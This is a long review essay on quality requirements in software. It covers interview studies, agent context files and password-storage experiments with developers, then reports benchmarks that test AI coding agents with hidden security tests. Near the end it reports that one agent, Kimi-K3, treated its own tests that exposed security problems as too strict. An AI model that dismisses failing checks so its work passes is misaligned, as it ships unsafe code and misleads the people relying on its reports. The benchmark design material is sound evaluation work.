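All three groups of interviewees were small. Ameller and colleagues recruited through their own industrial contacts, mostly reached small or medium-sized firms, and warn that only two of the projects were in critical domains. Their co-author Jordi Cabot writes on the blog Modeling Languages that the findings led to a debate with the software architect Frank Buschmann about whether they apply across software engineering. The 2011 study covers only embedded systems sold on an open market.

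Other interviews suggest that companies write down more of their quality requirements. *How Do Software Architects Specify and Validate Quality Requirements?*, which combined interviews with a survey, found that architects commonly specify quality requirements but rarely use automated techniques to validate them. In the companies that *Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements* (2022) covers, security and maintainability had the most precise definitions, while most companies didn't specify reliability at all. The Spanish interviews would lead one to expect nearly the reverse. Whether qualities are written down therefore seems to depend a lot on the organisation. The evidence that organisations rarely check them systematically is more consistent, though it comes from few studies.

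Reviews of the field haven't added much certainty. A systematic review from 2010, which Ameller and colleagues summarise, found only eighteen eligible empirical studies among 1,560 candidate papers. It reported no clear view on how to find out what qualities people need, and found that whether companies quantify them depends on the market and on cost. A later review by Jarzębowicz, in *A Qualitative Study on Non-Functional Requirements in Agile Software Development*, covers agile projects, which deliver software in small, frequent steps. People often accuse such projects of neglecting qualities while they deliver features. The review found very few studies of how agile teams handle qualities, but it identified several strategies for deciding when to raise them. Jarzębowicz then interviewed ten experienced practitioners, so this newer evidence also comes from a small group.

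Writing a requirement down may also make teams less likely to dismiss it later. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (Robiolo et al., 2019) reports that the pilot study at five companies suggested a link between missing documentation and later dismissal. But importance could explain the link, since teams are likely to document the requirements they already intend to keep.

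### Requirements with the wrong label

The interviewers mostly accepted the category "non-functional" as given. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) examined what companies put under that heading. They obtained eleven specifications from five companies, for systems in areas such as finance, railways and traffic management. The specifications contained 1,841 requirements. The companies had labelled 346 of them (18.8%) as non-functional or as concerning a quality. The share ranged from 3% to 40% in individual specifications.

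The researchers first excluded 56 of the 346 requirements because they were out of scope or too vague to understand. They then split requirements that covered several things, which produced 530 statements to classify. They classified a statement as behavioural if it described what the system does, either as seen from outside or within its components, and as representational if it described how the system is built or presented. For example, a limit on the delay before a railway system decodes a message is behavioural, while a rule that the system must run on a certain operating system is representational.

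Of the 530 statements, 74.7% described behaviour, including 51.5% that described behaviour visible from outside. The researchers argue that companies could have written system tests for almost all of this 51.5%. About 22% were mislabelled functions in the classical sense. *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) reports, from a follow-up survey of 103 practitioners, that the label affects how teams develop and test a requirement. A mislabelled function may therefore get less testing than a correctly labelled one.

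If half of the "non-functional" requirements describe outputs that a tester could observe, then a requirement doesn't lack a completion point just because it is non-functional. A numerical response-time limit can be as easy to check as a rule about invoice totals. Some of the difficulty that seems inherent in qualities may come from a habit of filing them separately and then not testing them.

However, the 51.5% probably overstates how much of the problem would disappear if companies classified requirements better. The researchers removed the statements they couldn't understand before counting, and those are the least likely to have a test. The figure also covers what companies could have tested, whether or not they did. In a preliminary study, independent raters agreed so little that the researchers refined the scheme and then classified all the statements together as a pair. Even then,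 the result depended on phrasing, as Glinz had warned. "The system shall authenticate the user" counted as behaviour visible from outside, while "the system shall contain an authentication component" counted as internal architecture.

Only 24 of the 530 statements (4.5%) concerned maintainability, compared with 104 about security. Most maintainability statements that concerned behaviour described the inside of the system, which output tests can't check. One specification required the architecture and programming to guarantee "easy and efficient maintainability". Output tests also can't distinguish the two versions of the invoice exporter, which produce the same files but differ in how long it takes to add a new currency.

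One of the specifications required, for security, that a password be valid for at most thirty days. A tester can confirm this, so the requirement has a completion point. But meeting it doesn't make the system secure, as with Glinz's rule about names and passwords. Individual requirements about qualities often have completion points, but meeting all of them doesn't complete the quality they were written for.

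Chung and Leite defend keeping non-functional requirements as a category on practical grounds. They argue that software engineers have to spell out what a program is for, often in a field they don't know, whereas nobody needs to specify that a car must carry people. They value the distinction between functional and non-functional requirements because it reminds engineers that functionality is just one quality among several. They also admit that the established schemes for sorting qualities contradict each other. For example, one divides performance into four parts, while another leaves it out.

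Mikroniek's *From Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), an article on systems engineering, suggests that the dispute is partly about which question to ask, since academics ask what a non-functional requirement is, while practitioners ask how to safeguard a property in their design. It lists three ways to do this: turning the property into functions, giving it a budget, and validating it on the whole system. In the invoice exporter, the rule about leading characters would turn part of security into a function. A two-second limit for the whole export, divided between the database and the file writer, would be a budget. Watching a blind user try the form would validate the whole system. Sorting requirements this way seems more useful than labelling them "non-functional", because each option implies a different kind of check.

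### What practitioners want from AI-generated code

Most of these studies predate AI-generated code. In workshops held by Sun and colleagues, practitioners from several organisations put maintainability and readability first, whereas security was the most common topic in academic research. The researchers describe this as a misalignment between academic and industry priorities.

The gap between what researchers study and what practitioners say they want may be smaller than it looks, because the review counts readability and modularity separately from maintainability. ISO/IEC 25010 treats modularity as part of maintainability, and readable code is easier to change. Maintainability accounts for 17.2% of the research, readability for 12.9% and modularity for 1.7%. Together they make up 31.8%, close to the 33.6% for security.

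A bigger limitation may be the kind of code that researchers examine. They used Python in 66.7% of maintainability evaluations and 60.9% of performance evaluations, compared with 44.1% of security evaluations. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience, since existing benchmarks favour Python. A company that maintains a large banking system in Java can't assume the results apply to its code.

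In workshops, as in interviews, what practitioners say they value can differ from what they do. They can rank maintainability first in a discussion and never mention it when they give an AI system a task. Similarly, the managers at the eleven Swedish companies ranked usability and performance highly and then worked on projects that dropped quality requirements.

### Instruction files for coding agents

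The instructions developers give coding agents are better evidence of what they actually ask for. Many projects contain an agent context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads at the start of each session. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 open-source repositories, covering three widely used coding agents. Two people independently labelled the kinds of instruction in a random sample of 332 files. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person helped settle the rest.

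| Subject of the instructions | Share of the 332 files |
|---|---|
| Running tests | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Maintenance | 44.6% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface and user experience | 8.7% |

Security appears in about 49 of the 332 files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers use the files to make agents functional and provide few guardrails for security or performance. Their figures support this for those two qualities, and usability is covered even less often. But the figures don't show that developers neglect qualities in general, since nearly half of the files contain guidance on maintenance, and many instructions about architecture and code style also help whoever changes the code later. This agrees with what practitioners said in the workshops.

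Some maintenance instructions are also precise enough to check. One project tells agents to preserve the names and arguments of functions that other programs rely on, and a script could compare these before and after a change. The maintenance label is broad, however, and also covers advice on finding and fixing bugs. The threshold for applying a label is also low, since a single sentence about security is enough to include a file in the 14.8%.

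Counting instructions instead of files gives a lower number. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 12,110 rule files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. The two figures are compatible because a file with two security instructions out of fifty would count fully towards the first figure, even though only 4% of its instructions concern security.

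Both numbers describe standing instructions in context files, so they leave out what a developer asks for in the prompt for a single task, such as a secure login page. Depending on the agent, developers had edited 59% to 67% of the files more than once, mostly adding short passages as new needs came up. The Spanish architects described their lists of requirements as changing in much the same way.

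The files seldom mention security, which matters more if agents follow what the files say. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which reviews this research, reports mixed results on whether context files help. In one study it cites, agents followed explicit instructions well but gained nothing from general overviews of a repository. This is consistent with Kadam's finding that general requests for high-quality code did little good. A rule about leading characters in customer names will probably do more to secure the invoice exporter than a request for secure code, but someone has to think of the rule first.

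### Qualities that nobody wrote down

None of these figures measures how secure or fast the resulting software was. They come from what interviewees remembered and believed, and from what people decided to write in documents. A missing requirement may have been unnecessary. A library that converts temperatures, for example, has little use for a section on security. Researchers would have to work out which projects needed such a section before judging how many of the other 85.2% of context files were cases of neglect.

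People can also meet a requirement that nobody has written down. One Spanish architect regarded performance and security as default requirements of any project, and another said he would never think of a system that wasn't secure. If they and their colleagues work that way, writing the requirements down might change very little. The staff training at the Swedish organisations may have had a similar effect. A reviewer who always asks about hostile input may have one too.

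Four of the Spanish architects relied on their technology. One gave no thought to document security because SharePoint, Microsoft's document management system, took care of it. This can be sensible, since the makers of a widely used platform usually know more about access control than a team of five. But a platform protects only against threats its makers anticipated. A document system may stop strangers from opening the exported invoices and still deliver a file containing a malicious formula to an authorised accountant.

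Coding agents have defaults too. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* examines whether the coding agent Claude Code could apply the security rules in context files through built-in controls, such as permissions or a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). A team that has blocked access to its passwords in the settings has less need to forbid that access in writing, so a count of written instructions would miss the protection.

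Habit and defaults could therefore make up for much of what the documents leave out, or for very little of it. The architects' confidence is not enough to tell which, because eleven of them said they had met every requirement, but none mentioned checking security. Finding out requires inspecting code that people wrote without any instruction about security, as researchers did in a series of experiments on password storage.

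## Experiments with developers who were not asked for security

Password storage suits this kind of experiment because a user who registers and logs in can't tell whether the site protects the password. A site that stores passwords exactly as typed passes the same functional tests as a safe one, and the difference is visible only in the database or the code.

The safe method is to salt and hash each password. Hashing puts the password through a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The site stores only the result, which is enough to check a later login. Salting adds a different random value to each password before hashing, so two users with the same password get different results and an attacker can't look them up in a ready-made table.

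Since 2017, Alena Naiakshina and various colleagues have given this job to students and freelancers and scored the results from 0 to 7. A solution earns one point for each of hashing, salting, a hash of at least 160 bits, enough repetitions to slow down an attacker's guesses, a function that needs a lot of memory, a random salt, and a salt of at least 32 bits. The common hashing function bcrypt adds a salt automatically and normally scores 6, which the researchers treat as the industry standard. MD5, an outdated function, scores 1 without a salt.

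### Students with and without the instruction

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) reports the first experiment. Twenty computer science students had a working day to add registration and login to an unfinished social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, collections of ready-made code for building websites. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extends the experiment to forty students.

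None of the 20 students without the security instruction stored the passwords securely. Two tried but gave up. Of the 20 with the instruction, 14 tried and 12 handed in a solution with at least some protection.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. In the first experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues found that some students who understood security well didn't apply what they knew, while some who knew very little wrote secure code. Most students, including those asked for security, worked on functionality first and treated security as an afterthought. Fifteen of the 28 who handed in insecure code said they would have protected the passwords for a real employer.

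### Freelancers hired by a fictitious company

To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up with a photo-sharing site whose developer had just left. They hired Java programmers on Freelancer.com to finish the registration feature, offered them either €100 or €200, and told about half of them to store the passwords securely. They accepted only working submissions, which 43 freelancers delivered. One freelancer suspected a study, and the researchers left him out of the statistics.

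| Pay offered | Secure first submissions, told | Secure first submissions, not told |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| €200 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The instruction made a statistically significant difference and the pay did not, although with about ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect of pay. Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200, which suggests that some of them count security as extra work.

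In these figures, "secure" means only that the freelancer used some form of hashing. Of the 21 who received the instruction, five reached 6 points in their first submission, and another five used MD5 without a salt.

If a submission stored passwords as plain text, the fictitious client replied, "Could you also store it securely?" Eighteen freelancers received this request, including three who had been told from the start to store passwords securely. Twelve of the eighteen then hashed the passwords. The median fix took about three hours, but one freelancer added bcrypt in four minutes and went from 0 points to 6. Another called the job "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. A third freelancer asked for €20 more.

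This freelancer may not have thought about the passwords, or may have considered them outside the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which unmeasured work suffers because it competes with measured work for effort, seems a less likely explanation, because four minutes is little effort compared with a job that had already taken a day. Several freelancers, including some who had the instruction, said that security belongs in the client's task description. One replied, "I cannot find it in requirements".

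The other six who received the request responded with methods that don't protect stored passwords. Three used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters and can be reversed without a key. Three used symmetric encryption, which anyone with the key can undo. Counting first submissions as well, eight freelancers used Base64 and six used encryption, and nearly all of those six built the key from the website's name. Many used the words "hashing" and "encryption" interchangeably, and one said of his Base64 passwords, "It is very tough to decrypt".

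The researchers did not challenge eight of these fourteen solutions, because they were imitating a client who knows nothing about security and so accepted anything in the database that looked scrambled. A real client who checked by eye would have accepted the work and ended the job at the same point.

ACM, the publisher, has issued a corrigendum to this paper. The notice on the paper doesn't specify the correction, so some of these figures may have changed.

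### Writing a specification first

In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) tested whether planning alone would remind developers that passwords need protection. They asked 138 developers, recruited on a website for study participants, to write code that stores a password. They required 61 of them, chosen at random, to first write a specification of how the code should behave, in any form from mathematical notation to rough notes. Neither group's instructions mentioned security, whereas the Bonn researchers had mentioned it to some of their participants.

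Having to write a specification first helped a little. The developers who had to do so averaged 1.03 on the same scale, against 0.47 for the other 77. Of those 77, 43 said they had made a plan anyway, and the 34 who hadn't averaged 0.38. The effect size between the specification group and these 34 was 0.209, where 0 means no difference and 1 would mean that every developer in one group outscored every developer in the other. This comparison is also slightly weaker evidence than the one with all 77, because the 34 had chosen not to plan. Across the whole sample, 62% scored 0. Two developers scored 6, and both had to write a specification first.

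In all, 38% of the developers hashed the password, and only 14% added a salt. The share who hashed was about twice that among the 2019 freelancers who hadn't been told to. The task may explain the difference, because it was only about storing a password. The code also didn't have to run, so a developer could earn the first point by calling an imaginary function named "hash".

Developers' confidence was a poor predictor of their scores. Those who believed they were following good practice averaged 0.79, and those who admitted that their solution was limited or that they knew no other way averaged 0.63. One developer stored the password as plain text and described a salted hash, which would have scored at least 3, only when Hallett and colleagues asked which threats the developer had considered.

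### Developers with AI assistants

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) returned to the registration task in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* and let all participants use an AI assistant to write the code. Some participants were told "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", some "Please use an AI Tool of your choice", some both and some neither.

The researchers first tested 21 students in a laboratory between August and November 2023. Only eight got the registration to work. Nobody in the group without instructions managed to store any user data, so that group's results provide no evidence of how its members would have protected a password. Four of the five students told both to use AI and about security hashed the passwords, compared with two of the five told only to use AI and one of the six told only about security.

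Because the groups were so small, the screen recordings are more informative than the counts. One student, told only to use AI, asked ChatGPT about password validation and got an answer that also mentioned bcrypt. The student adopted every suggestion except that one, and later said they would have stored the password securely if they had been working for a company. Two students given both instructions received a recommendation for bcrypt but had trouble importing the library. They asked ChatGPT for an alternative, and it gave them a single pass of a faster, less suitable hash function. One of the two solutions also lacked a salt.

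The only score of 7 came from a student who had no security instruction. This student already knew about hashing, read web security guidance from OWASP, and then had Microsoft Copilot write the code.

The larger part of the study ran from February to June 2024 with 80 freelancers from Upwork. Yardim and colleagues told them that they were taking part in research and assigned 20 to each condition. As in 2019, anyone who submitted unprotected passwords was asked to fix them, so each freelancer has a first and a final score.

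| Instruction | Hashed in first submission | First submission scored 6 | Mean first score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 | 4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 2 of 20 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store securely | 16 of 20 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 14 of 20 | 9 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The security instruction had a much larger effect than writing a specification did in the experiment by Hallett and colleagues. Compared with no instruction, the effect size on the same measure was 0.53 for the security instruction and 0.44 for both instructions together. If every freelancer given only the security instruction is paired with every freelancer given no instruction, the one with the instruction scores higher in 63% of pairs and lower in about 11%. Compared with the instruction to use AI alone, the effect sizes were 0.75 and 0.63, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant.

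The group told only to use AI had the lowest first scores, but they were not significantly lower than those of the group without instructions. Fifteen of its members used an assistant, and two of them hashed the passwords at first. So either the assistants of the time didn't add security unprompted, or the developers left it out, as the student had done with bcrypt.

It is harder to tell whether AI helps developers who are given a security instruction. Among the twenty freelancers instructed both to address security and to use AI, the thirteen who used AI scored far higher than the seven who didn't, with an effect size of 0.80. Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI use strengthened the effect of the security instruction. But the freelancers chose whether to use AI, and those who didn't may have paid less attention to instructions in general. Six of those seven also failed to hash the passwords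 in their first submission.

The researchers also credit AI with the improvement since 2019, when freelancers given the security instruction scored 1.8 points lower on average. AI may be the reason, but the two samples come from different platforms and were taken five years apart. In the group without instructions, three of the four freelancers who hashed the passwords straight away had not used AI.

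The freelancers were also poor judges of what they would have done without the instruction to store passwords securely. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway, but six of the 40 who didn't receive it actually did so.

The tools in this study are more than two years old. Yardim and colleagues argue that developers' habits change more slowly than their tools. That seems right for the habit of asking an assistant only about functionality. The low scores of the group told only to use AI are more likely to be out of date. If a newer assistant hashes passwords without being asked, a developer who copies its code will get that protection without thinking about security.

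### Objections to the experiments

Developers may behave differently when they know they are in a study and no real user can be harmed. The freelancers in the 2019 experiment believed the job was real, and 18 of the 22 without the security instruction still failed to hash the passwords at first. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment but told participants it was research. They counted 5 of 21 submissions as secure without the instruction and 15 of 22 with it, much as before, and concluded that the deception had made no large difference. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that freelancers behave similarly whether or not they know they are in a study. There is less detail on employees, but Yardim and colleagues report that a follow-up study that included company developers also found a significant effect of the instruction.

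The samples are small because programming tasks take participants a lot of time and cost researchers a lot of money, as Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, point out. But the results of the separate experiments are similar:

| Participants | Secure without the instruction | Secure with it |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017–2018 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
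| Freelancers, fictitious company | 4 of 22 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers, announced study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |
| Freelancers in 2024, free to use AI | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Freelancers in 2024, told to use AI | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The rows add up to 15 of 103 without the instruction and 70 of 103 with it. The sum is crude because the tasks and tools differed, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the developers who weren't given the instruction treated the stated function as the whole job, so AI systems aren't alone in neglecting security that nobody requested. The samples are too small to answer finer questions, such as whether better pay helps or whether an instruction to use AI does harm. Naiakshina was also one of the researchers on every experiment in the table, so a repeat of the same task by an unrelated team would be useful. The experiment by Hallett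 and colleagues is independent, and its low scores are consistent with these results.

A more serious limitation is that every experiment used the same task, password storage, which is one of the best-known problems in software security and has an accepted solution that fits into a few lines. Developers who forget to store passwords securely will probably also miss an obscure threat, such as a spreadsheet formula in a customer's name. But web frameworks automatically prevent some other kinds of attack, so neglecting those may do less damage. The results also can't be applied to maintainability or usability, which have no comparable list of seven points.

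### Asking for security or building it in

The experiments suggest two remedies, the first of which is to ask for security. A one-sentence request raised the share of secure submissions from about 15% to 68%. Asking late also worked. In 2024, 41 freelancers were asked to fix their first submission, and 33 of them then hashed the passwords. The group that had started without any instruction finished with the highest mean score, 5.2.

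However, a client has to know to ask for secure storage, and a request made after submission also requires someone to look in the database. The word "securely" is also vague. In 2024, only half of the freelancers told to store passwords securely reached 6 points on their first attempt. Six freelancers declined to change their submission after the request, and several of them were sure that Base64 or the database had already encrypted the passwords. A client could instead require bcrypt by name, which a reviewer can check in a minute, but the client would have to know about bcrypt.

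The other remedy is a secure default, where the tool protects the password unless the developer prevents it. The student experiments came close to testing this. Half the students used Spring, a framework that includes ready-made code for secure password storage, and the other half used JSF, where they had to put the protection together themselves. Among the students who protected the passwords, all but one in the Spring group scored 6, while scores in the JSF group ranged from 2 to 6.

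But the students who used Spring without being asked for security stored passwords in plain text, as did the others who were not asked. Developers had to seek out Spring's protection, so it improved the solutions of those who already wanted security and did nothing for the rest. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a framework that protects passwords unless the developer opts out and found none, so the strongest version of this remedy remains untested for passwords. They suspect such a framework would be very hard to build, because a database accepts any text a developer puts into it.

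Defaults did work at a smaller scale. In the 2019 study, every freelancer who used bcrypt got a random salt without having to know what a salt is. PBKDF2 requires the developer to supply one, and everyone who used it did. Of the 17 freelancers who chose other hashing functions, which don't require a salt, only three added one. Naiakshina and colleagues also cite an analysis of a web application that nine professional teams each built. In general, the frameworks' automatic features prevented vulnerabilities, but the teams didn't use the password-storage support that many of the frameworks offered.

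A default also has to be easy to install. The two students who gave up on bcrypt had the instruction, an assistant that recommended the right function, and sample code, but an import error led them to settle for something weaker.

Asking for security and providing secure defaults compete for the same budget. A request helps only when someone remembers to make it. A default works even on jobs where nobody thinks of security, but only against threats that its makers foresaw. Experts must also agree on what the default should be. They largely agree on password storage, but no default form suits both occasional and daily users of the invoice exporter. With AI agents, researchers have so far mostly tried asking, for instance with a one-sentence reminder about security, and have then run tests that the agent never sees.

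## Hidden security tests of code written by AI agents

Researchers can score a password solution by reading its code. Reading is too slow for hundreds of tasks and dozens of kinds of attack, so researchers who study coding agents use tests hidden from the agent. One set checks the requested behaviour, and a separate set attacks the program and records whether the attack works.

### How researchers build a task

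Suppose the bookkeeping firm released its invoice exporter with the formula problem, and a developer fixed it a year later by putting an apostrophe in front of dangerous names. Researchers could turn that history into a task as follows:

1. They save the vulnerable version of the program and the fixed one.
2. They delete the export code from the vulnerable version and leave the rest of the program in place.
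3. They describe what the deleted code did, for instance that it wrote one row per invoice, without mentioning security or hostile names.
4. An agent receives the incomplete program and the description, and writes the missing code.
5. When the agent stops, the researchers run the functional tests and the security tests. One security test registers a customer whose name is a formula, exports the file and checks whether a spreadsheet would run it.

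Before using the task, the researchers run all the tests on both saved versions. The vulnerable version has to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the fixed version has to pass both sets. This requirement would rule out the bookkeeping team's own test that names match character for character.

The two main results are the functional pass rate, which is the share of tasks whose solution passes all the functional tests, and the joint rate, which is the share whose solution also passes the security tests. Security tests alone would be misleading, because an agent could pass them without writing any code.

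*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this design to build a benchmark called SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI system what the software should do and barely reading the code it writes. The researchers started with more than 20,000 recorded security fixes in open-source projects and ended with 186 tasks, all in Python. AI agents deleted the code and wrote the feature requests. Another agent then compared each request with the fixed code, line by line. If the fix contained anything the request gave no reason to write, the process started again with a larger deletion. On average, the reference solution changes 175 lines in a project of about 236,000 lines.

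### BaxBench, SusVibes and newer models

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that was not built from past mistakes, had models write 28 web services in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Security experts designed the attacks, some of which look for unencrypted passwords in the files the service leaves behind. The best model's joint rate, the share of its solutions that were both correct and secure, was 38%. On average, about half of the models' correct solutions were insecure. When Kadam ran the same tasks on current models in 2026, three leading closed models had joint rates of 56% to 59%, and the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, had rates of 40% to 52%. The best joint rate rose from 38% to 59% in under two years.

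Agents did much worse on SusVibes. Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework produced working code most often, passing the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so nearly four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests. Gemini 3 Pro in the same framework passed both sets of tests slightly more often, on 12.9% of the tasks, but passed the functional tests on only 37.1%.

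One of Claude's failures was in Django, a widely used web framework. The missing function compares a typed password with the stored hash. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. Claude's version returned immediately. An attacker who times login attempts can use the difference to find out which usernames exist. As with Clarkson and Schneider's information-flow policies, no single login reveals the problem, so a tester has to compare two.

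Later agents have improved a lot. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has run SusVibes tasks throughout 2026. The table combines two entries from the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with two newer results from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

| Framework and model | Month in 2026 | Functional pass rate | Joint rate | Secure share of working solutions |
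|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The last column matters most to someone who accepts code once it works. The figure there tripled between the first row and the last, but more than half of the working solutions still failed a security test. Security also lagged in Kadam's separate runs, where every leading model, closed or open-weight, had a SusVibes pass rate 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests.

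Endor Labs told the agents to follow security best practices, so these scores don't show what the agents do when nobody mentions security. Endor Labs also estimates that a score from a single run may be off by two or three points, which is nearly the whole difference between the two September results. The framework can change a score by more than that. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had a joint rate of 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor in a later Endor Labs run.

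### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The largest test of agents on tasks that don't mention security is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), which covers 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 are published flaws in real projects. Five security experts built the other 35 as Java applications, based on vulnerabilities in their own companies' code. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, 450 in all, which require the agent to fill in missing functions, rewrite missing files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The missing code averages 155 lines for the smallest tasks and 4,120 for the largest.

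The published flaws came from a collection with its own security tests, but many of those tests only searched the code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. The experts rewrote them, with the help of an AI agent, so that each test attacks the running program. As a control, the researchers pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs, and kept the task only if the security tests still failed.

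An AI agent that had not seen the fixes wrote the specifications. A second agent, which had seen the fixes, looked for clauses that revealed the fix or that only the vulnerable code could satisfy, and rewrote them. The experts then did the same. The researchers also removed the projects' version histories and cut off internet access so that the agents couldn't look up the answer.

Each of six agents attempted every task once, at the highest reasoning effort available and with a limit of 500 turns, or steps of work.

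| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint rate | Secure share of working solutions | Vulnerabilities avoided in all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

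Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate and the lowest joint rate, so a buyer who compared only functional scores would have picked the agent with the least secure code. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, and that model also helped write the tests and specifications. Its scores are in the middle of the table, which suggests it gained no great advantage.

In the last column, a solution counts only if it works and is secure at all three sizes. The low figures mean that an agent may avoid a vulnerability when it fills in a function but introduce it when it writes the whole file. The agents also differed in which tasks they got right. At least one of the six produced a working and secure solution for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for Fable 5 alone. This supports having a second model review the first one's code, although 198 is a best case, because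 reaching it would require someone to identify the secure solution among the six.

Wu and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the joint rate stays level or rises as the agent writes more of the project. From the smallest tasks to the largest, the rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 22.0% to 26.7% for Fable 5. It fell slightly for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, and from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mainly because more of DeepSeek's large solutions didn't work at all. To explain the increases, the researchers suggest that existing code around a gap can lead an agent to reproduce the original design, including its flaw, while an agent that writes a whole module chooses its own design.

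### A settings importer that passed every functional test

One of the Java applications manages settings for other programs. It can export them as an archive of YAML files, a plain-text format for names and values, and import them from such an archive. The researchers removed the source file that handles both the export and the import. The specification required each file in the archive to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" but let the agent choose how to parse it.

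Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven other files, wrote 207 lines of Java and compiled them. It then wrote its own tests and found that the program would report a successful import of zero items when the archive was corrupt. It fixed this, added more checks and stopped after 27 turns and about 19 minutes, when all 33 of its checks passed. The solution also passed all 14 hidden functional tests.

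It failed all four security tests. A YAML file can contain a tag that names a Java class, and by default the parsing library creates an object of whatever class the tag names. The tests uploaded archives with such tags. Three tests got the server to create a file, and the fourth got it to contact an outside address. Anyone allowed to import settings could have done the same.

The library also has a safe mode that rejects these tags. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used it and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the default mode, as Kimi-K3 had. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file didn't compile.

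Kimi-K3 found and fixed a fault that its first tests had missed, but none of its 33 checks used an archive that an attacker might build. The experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Kimi-K3 typically did what the specification spelled out and little else. In some cases its own tests revealed a security problem, and it treated the test as too strict.

### Local checks and unstated policies

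The joint rate depends heavily on the kind of weakness. These figures pool the six agents:

| Kind of weakness | Example | Vulnerabilities | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads past the end of a list | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | An uploaded archive writes outside its folder | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | Text in a form runs as a command | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | An imported file creates objects on the server | 7 | 19.0% |
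| Access control | A user opens another user's records | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts a value it should reject | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | A user gets the server to fetch something private | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | A report includes a password | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to what each defence requires. Memory safety usually needs a check within the code the agent is writing, and careful programmers include such checks anyway. Defending against the weaknesses at the bottom requires a policy that the specification does not state, such as which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse. To set that policy, the agent would have to consider how people will use the program and how someone might attack it.

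A task from libheif, a library for image files, illustrates the first kind. The missing code follows references from one image to another until it reaches the original. The vulnerable version didn't check whether the list of references was empty. Five of the six agents handled an empty list. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, never discussed the case while working, but it wrote the loop in the usual way, which happens to be safe. GPT-5.6-Sol left out the check, and its program crashed on every malformed image.

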